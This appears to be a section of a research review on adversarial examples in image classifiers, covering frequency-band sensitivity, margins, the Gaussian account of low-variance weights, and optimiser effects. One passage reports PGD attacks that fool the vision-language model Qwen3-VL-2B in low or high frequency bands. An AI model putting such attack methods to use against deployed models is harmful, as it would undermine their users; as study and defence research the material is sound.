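The Gaussian account's third implication is that altering high frequencies changes a network's answer more easily than altering low ones. Filtering experiments don't test this, because they measure how much a network can learn from a band of frequencies. Several groups have tested it on standardly trained networks, which see only clean images during training. Their results depend on the dataset, and some of their apparent disagreements come from differences in how they measure sensitivity.

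### How researchers measure sensitivity

The simplest tool is the Fourier heat map. Yin and colleagues add a single wave, with a fixed ℓ2 length and a random sign, to each colour channel of every test image and record the error rate. The heat map plots this error rate for every wave, with low frequencies at the centre and high ones at the edges. Because the wave isn't tailored to the image, it has to be large to have an effect. On CIFAR-10 its length was 4, which changes a typical pixel by an eighth of the brightness range, about four times 8/255, a common limit for adversarial attacks.

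To measure a perturbation spectrum, researchers attack the network, compute the Fourier transform of each finished perturbation, and average over many images. Most studies use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the network's loss and pulls the perturbation back within the budget after each step. The spectrum depends on the attack as well as on the network. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The sign of a smooth wave is a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at higher odd multiples of the original frequency (three times, five times and so on). So ℓ∞ perturbations contain more fine detail than the gradients that produce them.

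One can also confine the attack to a frequency band. Maiya and colleagues apply the DCT to the gradient at each PGD step, set every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero, and transform back. The lower the network's accuracy under this attack, the more sensitive it is to the band. (They point out that the sign operation makes their ℓ∞ version leak somewhat into other bands, while the ℓ2 version stays inside.) In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead run an ordinary attack, filter the finished perturbation, and add only its low-frequency or high-frequency part to the image.

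The margin in a subspace is the smallest ℓ2 perturbation within that subspace that changes the predicted class. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly treats the network as linear around the current point and moves to the nearest estimated boundary, until the prediction changes. The subspaces are square blocks of DCT coefficients, taken along the diagonal from the lowest frequencies to the highest.

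The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction separates the classes and the other 99 contain only noise. A trained network's median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. In a random three-dimensional subspace it was 28, because such a subspace almost always has a small component along the useful direction. The method therefore works only if the chosen axes roughly match the features the network uses. On some real image datasets, margins differed clearly between DCT blocks, whereas a random set of perpendicular axes showed no differences.

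The approach that needs the least computation uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, without running an attack. Since the Fourier transform only changes the axes, the transform of this gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use this to define a measure called Fourier sensitivity. They average the gradient over the colour channels, take its Fourier transform, square the magnitude of each coefficient, add up the squares in rings of equal frequency, and divide each ring's sum by the total.

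These measures would not look alike even for a single linear classifier. Suppose its score is wᵀx, with weight wₖ on wave k, and write w_S for the part of w that lies in a band S:

| Measurement | Quantity it reflects in a linear classifier | Result if all waves have equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier heat map | Size of wₖ, one wave at a time | The same error rate everywhere |
| Spectrum of an ℓ2 perturbation | Size of wₖ | Flat |
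| Attack confined to S | ‖w_S‖ | Stronger in bands with more waves |
| Margin in S | Size of the score divided by ‖w_S‖ | Equal for bands with equally many waves |
| Fourier sensitivity | Sum of wₖ² over a ring | Rises with frequency, since outer rings hold more waves |
| Removing a wave from the image | Size of wₖ times the wave's amplitude in the image | Falls with frequency, as the amplitudes do |

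Some studies measure how much a frequency matters to a network by removing it from the image, as described in the last row. Removing a low frequency changes a photograph far more than removing a high one, so this test gives low frequencies higher scores even when the network is equally sensitive to both. Maiya and colleagues report such scores for TinyImageNet and ImageNet, with the highest at low frequencies. That result alone would not show that the networks are more sensitive to low frequencies.

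### Evenly spread perturbations on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with PGD and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. They describe these perturbations as "uniformly distributed across frequency components", but more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are.

A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency can still look like fine-grained noise next to a photograph. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, the lowest 16-by-16 block contains a quarter of the frequencies, so an evenly spread perturbation has a quarter of its energy there. A photograph has about three-quarters of its variance in the same block, by Field's rule of equal energy per octave. A claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency may therefore mean that they have more energy at high frequencies than at low ones, or only that they have a larger share of their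 energy at high frequencies than photographs do.

What would an even spectrum mean in the Gaussian model? Yin and colleagues don't work this out, but the calculation is short. The most damaging ℓ2 perturbation of a linear classifier points along its weights, so an even spectrum requires equal weights. Since wᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ², equal weights require μᵢ to be proportional to σᵢ². The number of standard deviations by which direction i separates a class mean from the midpoint is then

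μᵢ/σᵢ, proportional to σᵢ.

Each high frequency must therefore separate the classes less well than each low one. Under 1/f² power, the fastest wave along a 32-pixel row has 1/256 of the variance of the slowest and 1/16 of its standard deviation. If the two waves have equal weights, the class gap is 256 times smaller at the fastest wave, and the separation (the gap divided by the standard deviation) is 16 times smaller. If the slowest wave alone classified 56.4% of images correctly, the fastest alone would classify 50.4% correctly.

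Other assumptions about the classes lead to different spectra. If every wave separated the classes by the same number of standard deviations, weight would grow in proportion to frequency, and the fastest wave in the perturbation would have 16 times the amplitude of the slowest. If the gap between the classes were instead the same size along every wave, the factor would be 256. The spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured has neither of these slopes, so a Gaussian explanation of CIFAR-10 requires class information per wave to decline towards high frequencies. Goh's measurements on trucks and frogs also suggest such a decline.

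High frequencies remain vulnerable despite the decline. Equal weights correspond to r = ½ in the previous section's calculation, where r is the factor by which a single wave's usefulness changes per octave. Each octave then adds the same amount to D², but an attacker who can change only one octave can move the score twice as far as an attacker who can change only the octave below. As a group, high frequencies are therefore the most vulnerable part of the spectrum, even though a single high-frequency wave is no more vulnerable than a single low-frequency one.

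An even spectrum is still weak evidence for the Gaussian account. Weights unrelated to the data, such as those left over from random initialization, would also spread evenly over all frequencies. So would the fine-grained weights that an overfitted classifier puts on directions where the data barely vary. If the attack uses the signs of the gradient, it may also cause some of the evenness.

In the heat map of the same kind of network, noise along almost every wave caused many errors, except at the very lowest frequencies, where it did little harm. Networks may tolerate the lowest frequencies because photographs of the same object differ greatly in overall brightness and shading. This would fit the Gaussian account, in which a large σᵢ² reduces the weight.

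### Differences between datasets

Results on CIFAR-10 do not generalize well to other datasets. Maiya and colleagues computed the DCT of the gradient for networks under attack and averaged it over each validation set. The largest values were at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but in the low-to-middle range on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They also attacked each of the 64 frequencies in a DCT block separately, with similar results. High-frequency attacks succeeded more often on the CIFAR-10 network, and lower-frequency ones on the other two. They conclude that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset, so adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

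They ran three checks. The differences between datasets that they found with ResNet-18 also appeared with a second architecture, VGG-16, and with ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 result matters because ℓ2 perturbations lack the extra fine detail that the sign operation creates. They also report similar behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures before training. If the contrast with CIFAR-10 came only from resolution, shrinking the pictures should have moved the sensitivity towards higher relative frequencies, so resolution alone does not seem to explain the contrast.

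Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues obtained a similar ordering from margins. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, and on CIFAR-10 they were nearly the same across the spectrum. The CIFAR-10 pattern agrees with the even perturbation spectrum that Yin and colleagues found. Within each dataset, different convolutional networks had similar margins, and it made little difference whether the images came from the training set or the test set. Blocks away from the diagonal of the DCT followed the same trend. (When they swapped high and low frequencies in the training images, the margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too, which bears on the question of whether the data cause the pattern.)

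Krishnamachari and colleagues measured the Fourier sensitivity of networks and found that it peaks at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at middle frequencies on ImageNet, and at low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They averaged over 1,000 images for each network, and the sensitivities varied little between images. On ImageNet, sensitivity differed somewhat between architectures, and a vision transformer was more sensitive to high frequencies than several of the convolutional networks.

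| Dataset | Maiya and colleagues: gradients and single-frequency attacks | Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues: margins | Krishnamachari and colleagues: peak of Fourier sensitivity | Huang and colleagues: more harmful part of a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High | Nearly even | High | High |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | High | Low |
| TinyImageNet | Low to middle | – | – | Low |
| ImageNet | Low to middle | Smallest at low | Middle | – |
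| MNIST | – | Smallest at low | – | – |
| SVHN | – | – | Low | – |

The two results for CIFAR-100 look contradictory, and so, to a lesser degree, do the high peak and the nearly even margins for CIFAR-10. Both can be explained by the fact that Fourier sensitivity sums over all the waves in a ring. Up to the edge of the spectrum, the number of waves in a ring grows in proportion to its frequency, so if a network had equal weight on every wave, its Fourier sensitivity would rise steadily with frequency. It would still rise if the squared weight per wave fell more slowly than 1/f. A CIFAR-100 network can therefore have somewhat more weight on each low-frequency wave than on each high-frequency one, as the filtered perturbations suggest, and its Fourier sensitivity can still peak in the outer rings.

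The same correction applies to ImageNet. Rings at higher frequencies contain more waves, so where the ring-sum curve peaks, the weight per wave must already be falling. ImageNet networks are therefore most sensitive to individual waves at frequencies below the mid-range peak. This brings the gradient results closer to the margin results and to those of Maiya and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images have the same size and come from the same larger collection but fall into ten and a hundred classes, respectively. At equal bandwidth, the high-frequency part of a PGD perturbation reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part reduced it more on CIFAR-100. Resolution cannot explain this difference, but the set of classes can. Separating a hundred classes may require different features than separating ten, and in the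 Gaussian model, changing the class means changes the weights even if the covariance stays the same.

A network's sensitivity to small changes in a frequency band also differs from its dependence on that band. Huang and colleagues tested their standard networks on images with the high frequencies removed. Keeping only the lowest 32 by 32 block of the 64 by 64 frequencies reduced accuracy on TinyImageNet from 60.5% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-10, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 frequencies reduced it from 94.4% to 46.7%. The TinyImageNet network lost a larger share of its accuracy, even though small attacks on it do more damage at low frequencies than at high ones.

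This is partly because removing the high frequencies changes an image more than the attacker does. By Field's rule, the top octave of a 64-pixel image contains about a fifth of its variance. If a typical pixel deviates from the mean by a quarter of the brightness range, removing that octave changes it by about 28/255, compared with the attacker's 8/255. A network can therefore depend on the fine detail naturally present in images and still be relatively insensitive to a small amount of added detail.

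### Perturbations follow the network's gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues plotted the spectra of PGD perturbations next to the Fourier sensitivity of the attacked networks, and the two matched closely. When they added a training penalty that made a network most sensitive to middle frequencies, the perturbations also moved to middle frequencies. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations for two networks trained on the same dataset can have different spectra if the networks rely on different frequencies.

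Much of this agreement follows from how PGD works, as Krishnamachari and colleagues acknowledge. A single ℓ2 step of PGD is the rescaled gradient, so its spectrum must match the gradient's. The finding is mainly a reason not to treat perturbation spectra and gradient spectra as independent evidence. It also rules out a fixed frequency signature for adversarial perturbations, which a defender could detect without knowing the network.

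Krishnamachari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attacks restricted to low frequencies did not easily fool standard ImageNet networks. This is compatible with the small low-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found, because the strength of an attack confined to a band depends on ‖w_S‖, which grows with the number of waves in the band. A narrow low-frequency band contains only a small share of the waves, so an attack restricted to it can be weak even if each of its waves is more effective than a typical high-frequency one.

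### Heat maps and margins on ImageNet

Two well-known results on ImageNet networks also seem to conflict. The heat map of Yin and colleagues shows low error in a small area at the centre and high error around it, which suggests that the network resists low-frequency noise and fails at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins that are smallest at low frequencies and largest at high ones, which suggests that the network is most sensitive to low frequencies.

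Most of the conflict disappears because the heat map shows only the central 63 by 63 frequencies out of 224 by 224. It stops at 31 cycles per picture, while the highest frequency along a row is 112 cycles, so it covers only the lower part of the spectrum and leaves out 92% of the waves. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues also give a complete map, made with noise of ℓ2 length 40 instead of 15.7. On that map, the error rate is at least 95% in a large area around the centre, and the highest errors are in that area rather than at the edges. By both methods, then, ImageNet networks are less sensitive to the highest frequencies than to low and middle ones.

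A smaller disagreement remains about the lowest frequencies, where the heat map shows robustness but the small margins indicate sensitivity. One reason may be that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used wide blocks, of 16 by 16 DCT coefficients for ImageNet. Coefficient k has k/2 cycles per picture, so the first block reaches 7.5 cycles and may include many waves outside the dark centre of the heat map. DeepFool can use whichever waves in the block change the classification most easily, so the margin can be small even if the network is robust to the lowest frequencies.

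The two methods also differ in how they construct their perturbations. The heat map uses one wave with a random sign, so half the time the noise pushes the score away from the boundary. DeepFool sets the sign and strength of every wave in the block, in each colour, separately for each image. With three colour channels, a block has 768 directions. In a linear classifier with equal weights in all of them, the best combination moves the score √768, or about 28, times as far as a single wave of the same norm. This explains why heat maps need such large noise, but not why the two methods rank the frequencies differently, because the factor is the same in every block.

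The order could be different for a deep network because its boundary, unlike a linear classifier's, may be close to an image in a few unusual combinations of low frequencies and far away in most others. Random low-frequency noise resembles a change in lighting, and the training images contain many examples of that. Such noise would seldom hit one of the unusual combinations, but a search would find them. The margin is therefore more relevant to adversarial perturbations than the heat map, since it measures the worst case nearby rather than average behaviour at a large distance.

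### What the ImageNet results imply for the Gaussian account

In these measurements, ImageNet networks put less weight on each high frequency than on each low one, which counts against a simple version of the Gaussian account. As the previous section noted, variance alone would make ImageNet networks prefer high frequencies more strongly than CIFAR-10 networks do. The Gaussian model can produce these weights only if μᵢ falls faster than σᵢ², which would make the class gap at the highest frequency less than 1/12,500 of the gap at the lowest.

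That is possible, but the explanation then depends on how class information declines with frequency, which none of these studies measured independently. Without that measurement, one can choose the μᵢ to fit any set of weights.

The margins are also consistent with a weaker version, in which high frequencies are the most vulnerable as a group. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave all blocks the same number of waves, but higher octaves contain more. If r = 0.4, as in the previous section's example, the weight on a single wave falls by 20% per octave. Over the 6.8 octaves between the slowest and the fastest wave along a row, margins in equal-sized blocks would then grow by a factor of about 4.6, which is the pattern they found on ImageNet. But the top octave as a whole would still be the easiest to attack, as in that example.

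Testing this version would require comparing margins in whole octaves. The ring sums of Krishnamachari and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Each octave has twice as many rings as the one below it, so the octave total can keep growing somewhat past the frequency where the ring curve peaks. The curve peaks at mid-range frequencies on ImageNet, so the most vulnerable octave is probably in the middle or upper part of the spectrum. It may be much lower on SVHN, where the curve peaks at low frequencies.

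### Perturbations along principal components

Frequency is only a stand-in for variance, which can be measured directly. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, did this for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Mouton took the networks with the best, middle and worst test accuracy from each of four collections. For each network, Mouton used DeepFool to find minimal perturbations for 10,000 images, then expressed them in terms of the principal components of the training images.

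The calculation takes the absolute size of the perturbation along each component and scales it so that the largest value for each image is one. It then adds up the values over all images and divides by the grand total, which gives each component's share. Mouton sorted the components by variance and divided them into three groups:

| Components | Share of the data's variance | Share of the perturbations |
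|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | Less than about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | Largest per component |
| Lowest | 1% | Small per component, 40–80% together |

The perturbations thus avoid the directions in which images vary most, as the Gaussian account implies. But as the variance falls, the share per component rises only until the middle group and is lower in the last one. In Gaussian terms, μᵢ/σᵢ² grows while the variance shrinks faster than the class gap, and falls once the gap shrinks faster. Directions with almost no variance seem to contain too little class information to receive much weight.

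The group totals depend partly on how many components each group contains. A few components hold 70% of the variance, so the top group would receive a small share even if the perturbations were spread evenly across components. The lowest group contains many components, which raises its total. Mouton sums absolute values, whereas an ℓ2 budget counts squares, and this exaggerates the effect. For example, if one component has a coefficient of 10 and a hundred others have coefficients of 1, the hundred small ones make up 91% of the sum of absolute values but only 50% of the squared length. The share per component is more informative, and it is highest for the middle group.

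Perturbations for different networks in the same collection mostly had similar profiles, except for those of the least accurate networks in three of the four collections. On SVHN, the profiles for two of the three networks peaked closer to the high-variance end, in line with the low-frequency sensitivity that Krishnamachari and colleagues found on that dataset.

Mouton also ran the search with the perturbation confined to the components of highest variance. The networks still changed their predictions, but only when the perturbations were large enough for a person to see easily. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations blacked out parts of the object or altered its colour. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, a faint shoe appeared over a pair of trousers, which the network then classified as an ankle boot. The unrestricted perturbations were invisible. So these networks rely somewhat on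 high-variance directions, but an attacker needs much larger perturbations to exploit this.

This is the most direct evidence for the Gaussian account in standardly trained networks, but it has two limits. First, the networks had at most 12 convolutional layers and the images were 32 pixels wide, so the result does not cover ImageNet, where the frequency measurements are least favourable to the account. Second, the components were computed from all training images together, so Mouton's analysis does not show the size of the gap between classes relative to the spread within them.

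### Vision-language models

Large models that answer questions about pictures combine an image encoder with a language model. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They ran PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, either without restriction or with the perturbation projected into a low or a high frequency band at each step:

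| Attack | Success rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High frequencies only | 82.3% | 94.8% |

An attacker can therefore fool this model with either band and gains almost nothing from using both. This contradicts the claim that such models are vulnerable only at high frequencies or only at low ones. We can't tell from the table whether they are equally sensitive to both, because at this budget nearly every answer changes in all three conditions. The table would look the same if one band needed a budget of 1/255 and the other 4/255.

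Wani and colleagues also added random noise from each band. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise each changed about half of the model's answers. That rate is surprisingly high, given that rotating the picture changed only 12%, so the similarity between the bands is more informative than the rate itself. When they removed frequencies from either end of the spectrum, the model's preference for its original answer over the runner-up shrank gradually, well before the answer changed. They conclude that the model depends on both bands together. One would need to measure the smallest perturbation in each band that changes the answer to find out which band the model is more sensitive to, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did for image classifiers.

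## Do networks use low-variance directions because they are informative or because training leaves them unconstrained?

On the Gaussian account, networks put weight on low-variance directions because it improves accuracy. But training might also leave weight on these directions because it barely changes the output on clean images. We call the first kind of weight informative and the second unconstrained. Only informative weight lowers accuracy when it is removed.

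### Why the perturbations look alike

For a linear classifier with weights w and class means ±μ, the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary is a product of two factors:

wᵀμ/‖w‖ = [wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw)] × [√(wᵀΣw)/‖w‖].

Accuracy is Φ of the first factor. The second factor is the standard deviation of the data along the direction of the weight vector. In the worked example, the factors are 2.24 and 0.11, so the distance is 0.25.

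If a classifier is accurate, the first factor is at least about 2, so its boundary can lie very close to the data only if the second factor is tiny. Its weights must therefore point in a direction of low variance, whether or not those weights improve accuracy. To find out why a classifier uses that direction, researchers have to change the data's information, the data's variance or the training method, and see whether the vulnerability changes.

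### Training on perturbations alone

If perturbations exploit the weight a network places on informative directions, another network should be able to learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in their relabelling experiment. They perturbed images slightly towards a target class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. They chose the targets at random in one version and based them on the original class in the other, so that every image of a dog, for example, was labelled as a cat.

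| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.)

Unconstrained weight alone could not produce these results. Suppose the first network's weight lay on a direction u along which natural images never vary. The perturbations would push images along u, and the new network could fit its training set by using their position on u. But ordinary test images all have the same position on u, so the new network could only guess, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

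Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the new network could also succeed by using robust features, because a small perturbation shifts them slightly towards the target class. When the targets are random, these features are otherwise uncorrelated with the new labels, so even a slight shift is a usable signal. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack of size 0.1 can't reverse the feature's sign, but with random targets it raises the feature's correlation with the new label from zero to about 0.1, which a network can learn from.

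To measure this leakage, Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear model and trained a classifier on those features alone. It reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because non-linear robust features might leak more. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak may explain a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests.)

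On the other set, the robust features gave 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because they mislead the new network. If every dog is relabelled as a cat and every cat as a dog, the feature in the example has a correlation of −1 with the new label, and the attack raises that correlation only to −0.9. Ilyas and colleagues say they built this set partly to rule out leakage, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7% accuracy it gave.

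So standard networks put some weight on informative features that small perturbations can exploit. The experiment doesn't show how much, because a perturbation can exploit informative and unconstrained weight at once, and the new network needs only the informative part. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes too, and cite adversarial examples built by Nakkiran from which networks cannot learn to classify ordinary images. The results also don't show that the informative features are high frequencies, since a feature can be any function of the image.

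Ilyas and colleagues ran another experiment that removed information from the data without removing much variance. For each training image, they took an unrelated image from the dataset and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's final representations of the two images matched. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Features that the network doesn't use still come from the unrelated image, so they vary naturally but no longer predict the label.

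Standard training on these images produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust on ordinary test images. When Ilyas and colleagues built the set with a standard network instead, the network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the set. If training had merely left the weight on the ignored directions unconstrained, that weight should have remained, because the data still vary as little along those directions as before. The argument assumes that adjusting the images doesn't change the ignored features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Under that assumption, these results are the clearest evidence that much of the vulnerability comes from weight on informative directions.

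### Directions shared by accuracy and attack

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, searched trained networks for the directions that determine each class. They moved images to the decision boundary between a class and its closest competitor, measured how the boundary curves there, and averaged the results over many images. Moving along the most curved directions pushed almost any image into or out of the class. For example, adding a mild pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog. Moving along the flattest directions hardly changed the scores.

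Jetley and colleagues then projected images onto subsets of these directions. In many cases, a few of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, and the same directions contained most of the length of adversarial perturbations from three attack methods. They conclude that accuracy and vulnerability are inseparable in current networks, because suppressing the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy.

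The directions that networks rely on for accuracy do overlap with those along which they are vulnerable, but this is equally consistent with training leaving low-variance directions unconstrained. For example, a linear classifier could have weights w + ku, where w is useful and natural images don't vary along u. Projecting an image onto w + ku leaves its score unchanged, so this direction preserves all the accuracy. It is also the direction of the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation, even if nearly all the weight is on u. Suppressing w + ku would destroy accuracy, but suppressing only u would make the classifier more robust without reducing accuracy. To separate the two explanations, one would have to split the vulnerable directions into high-variance and low-variance parts.

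Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool, which searches for minimal perturbations, to subspaces of different sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR images, the perturbations were smallest in the subspaces that captured most of the images' energy. Some of this relationship is automatic, because adding directions to a subspace can't reduce the energy it captures or lengthen the smallest perturbation within it. The result is therefore weaker evidence against explanations based on low variance than it first appears.

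### Changing the frequencies in the training data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each training image's DCT coefficients, so that coarse structure became fine detail and vice versa, and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins had been small at low frequencies and large at high ones, and this pattern largely reversed. On CIFAR-10, the margins were already nearly even, so there was little to reverse.

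The data therefore strongly influence where networks are sensitive. Reversing the coefficients only relabels the axes of image space, so in the Gaussian model the weights would reverse exactly. The networks' margins reversed nearly, but not exactly, so the architecture may also have an effect. The experiment does not show whether networks use low-variance directions because they are informative or because training leaves them unconstrained, since the reversal moves the variance and the class information together.

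In a second, more revealing intervention, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 frequencies in the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images from scratch became nearly invariant to the missing frequencies and reached 89.67% test accuracy, a few points below what networks usually reach on full images. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' standard network lost about half its accuracy when the test images were filtered in the same way. Ordinary training thus produces a network that depends on high frequencies, although a network that never sees them does almost as well.

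Filtering high frequencies out of the training images removes both their information and their variance, and the two explanations predict different results. If a network puts weight on high frequencies because they are informative, the weight should disappear once they contain no information. If the weight is there because training doesn't constrain it, filtering should leave it even less constrained, since no training image has any energy at those frequencies.

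The best test is whether a network loses the weight it already has on high frequencies once they are removed from the training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the network trained on full images and trained it on the filtered ones for a few more passes at a low learning rate. It also became invariant to high frequencies, and reached 90.79% accuracy. Gradient descent could not have done this in a linear model, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input along that direction, so the weight never changes where the input is always zero. Deep networks evidently lose some of their weight on directions that are no longer present in the data. One possible reason is that the same few numbers in a convolutional filter determine its response to both low and high frequencies, so training on one band also changes the response to the other.

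### Tilting a boundary at no cost

The case for unconstrained weight begins with a short proof. Tanay and Griffin showed that one can make a linear classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without changing any of its predictions, if there is a direction along which the data don't vary. Centre the data at zero and let u be a vector of length one with uᵀx = 0 for every natural image x. Leave out the offset, and replace the weights w with

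w′ = w + ku.

Then w′ᵀx = wᵀx + k(uᵀx) = wᵀx, so every natural image keeps its score. The distance from x to the new boundary is

|w′ᵀx|/‖w′‖ = |wᵀx|/‖w + ku‖.

As k increases, the numerator stays fixed and the denominator grows without limit, so the distance approaches zero. The boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the sheet on which the data lie, but it still crosses the sheet in the same place.

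Something similar is possible in a non-linear network. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin added weight on low-variance directions to an SVHN network by hand. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067. We therefore can't tell from test accuracy how much weight a network puts on low-variance directions. But neither the proof nor the altered network shows that ordinary training puts any there.

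Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines used low-variance directions after ordinary training when regularisation was weak. The weights never moved along directions with no variance, because a classifier can only overfit to variation that happens to separate the training examples. The most accurate classifier in their series put weight on each group of directions roughly in proportion to that group's standard deviation. This fits the Gaussian account only if the gaps between the classes shrink faster than the variances.

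Whitening the data before training changed the result. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, giving every component a variance of one. Regularisation then penalises a given weight equally on every component, but the same weight, converted back to pixels, is larger for components with smaller standard deviations. The classifier's error rate was still only 1.5%, yet perturbations with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening had magnified them enormously. These components carried no information about digits. The classifier was sensitive to them because regularisation penalised the weights in whitened units rather than pixel units.

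### The same data with different optimisers

Ma and colleagues looked for unconstrained weight in deep networks by comparing optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, estimated from a small batch of examples. The adaptive methods Adam and RMSProp also divide each change by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so parameters with small gradients get relatively larger steps.

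Ma and colleagues trained networks with all three on seven datasets and chose the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy. Within each dataset, accuracy on clean images was similar. The table shows accuracy on perturbed images, averaged over random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
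| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

(Caltech101 is a set of object photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation sizes differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

Networks trained with SGD were more robust on every dataset, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The most accurate rule for a dataset does not depend on the optimiser, so the Gaussian account can't explain these gaps by itself.

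Ma and colleagues attribute them to what they call irrelevant frequencies. They removed parts of the spectrum from the training images and tested the networks on unaltered images. Accuracy stayed high even when they set more than half of the DCT coefficients to zero, whether they chose those with the highest frequencies or those with the least energy. They claim that training teaches networks to use the relevant frequencies correctly but leaves their use of the others "under-constrained".

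To test this, they divided the DCT spectrum into ten bands with equal numbers of coefficients and added random noise of equal strength to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimisers. In higher bands, the noise soon stopped affecting the networks trained with SGD, but it often still affected those trained with Adam and RMSProp. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were especially sensitive to noise in the sixth, seventh and eighth bands. Their extra sensitivity is therefore mostly to frequencies they didn't need to use.

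#### How sign descent adds useless weight

Ma and colleagues then worked out how an optimiser could cause this in a linear model. Their images are rows of three pixels, for which the DCT has three waves:

- flat: (1, 1, 1)/√3
- slope: (1, 0, −1)/√2
- zigzag: (1, −2, 1)/√6

The images contain the flat wave with variance 0.01 and the slope with variance 0.0025, but never the zigzag. The model must predict 5 times the flat coefficient plus 10 times the slope coefficient. Any weight on the zigzag fits the data equally well. If a model with weights w fits perfectly, an ℓ2 attack of size ε causes a loss of ε²‖w‖²/2, so the most robust among these models has no weight on the zigzag.

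Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in each weight by 1 − ησ² at each step, where σ² is the variance of the corresponding wave. The zigzag has zero variance, so its weight stays at its random starting value. One such weight is harmless if it starts small, but in an image with thousands of unused frequencies the effects of these weights add up. The simplest remedy is to start all the weights at zero.

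Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam and RMSProp that keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The gradient over the three pixels is

(A + B, A, A − B),

where A is proportional to the remaining error in the flat weight and B to the remaining error in the slope weight. This gradient contains no zigzag, because (A + B) − 2A + (A − B) = 0. But suppose that A and B are both positive and B is larger. The signs are then (1, 1, −1), which do contain a zigzag, of size (1 − 2 − 1)/√6 ≈ −0.82. Taking signs has created a component that was absent from the gradient. Each such step moves the zigzag weight by 0.82η in the same direction, until the error in the flat weight reaches zero and begins to alternate in sign. After that, the zigzag steps roughly cancel, and nothing removes the weight that has built up.

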